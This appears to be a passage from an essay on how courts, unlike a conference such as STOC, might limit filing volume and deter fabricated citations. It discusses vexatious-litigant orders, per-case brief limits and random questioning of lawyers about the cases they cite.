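STOC can refuse an author's sixth paper because the author can send it to another conference. A court cannot cap a lawyer's clients at five in the same way, because defendants do not choose to be in court and the US Constitution guarantees people a chance to be heard before a court takes their property or liberty.

Courts can restrict individuals who abuse the system. California's law on vexatious litigants covers, among others, people who have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves. A judge can order them to get permission before starting another case without a lawyer, and they get it only if the new case appears to have merit and is not meant to harass or delay. Federal judges issue similar orders under their general powers. In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped waiving fees for one type of petition from a man who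 had sent it 73 earlier filings since 1971 (In re McDonald). It reasoned that even a frivolous paper uses up some of the court's limited resources. Four justices dissented.

These orders punish past abuse by requiring a check on future filings. Judges have already used them against fabricated citations, as the Florida appeals court did when it barred a litigant from filing without a lawyer. But the orders can do little about the overall volume of filings. California's five-case test takes years to meet, and its permission requirement does not apply to cases that a lawyer files. A judge must also give each person notice and a chance to object, which takes court time.

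Limits within each case are easier to reconcile with the right to be heard, because they apply equally to both sides. Federal appeals courts already limit a main brief to 13,000 words, and some trial courts allow each side only one motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial. A court could also limit how many authorities a brief cites. Reducing the usual 40 citations in the earlier examples to 20 would save the signing lawyer 100 minutes of checking, and the opponent the same. Complicated cases would need exceptions, as they do for word limits.

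Courts are also better placed than STOC to test understanding, because a judge can question the lawyer in person. Judges decide many motions without a hearing, and holding one for every brief would be far too slow. But a court that received 1,000 briefs could pick 50 at random and question each signer for ten minutes about the cases cited, which would take a little over eight hours. Even a lawyer who considers a fabrication very unlikely would then have a reason to read the cases, because a judge might ask about their holdings.
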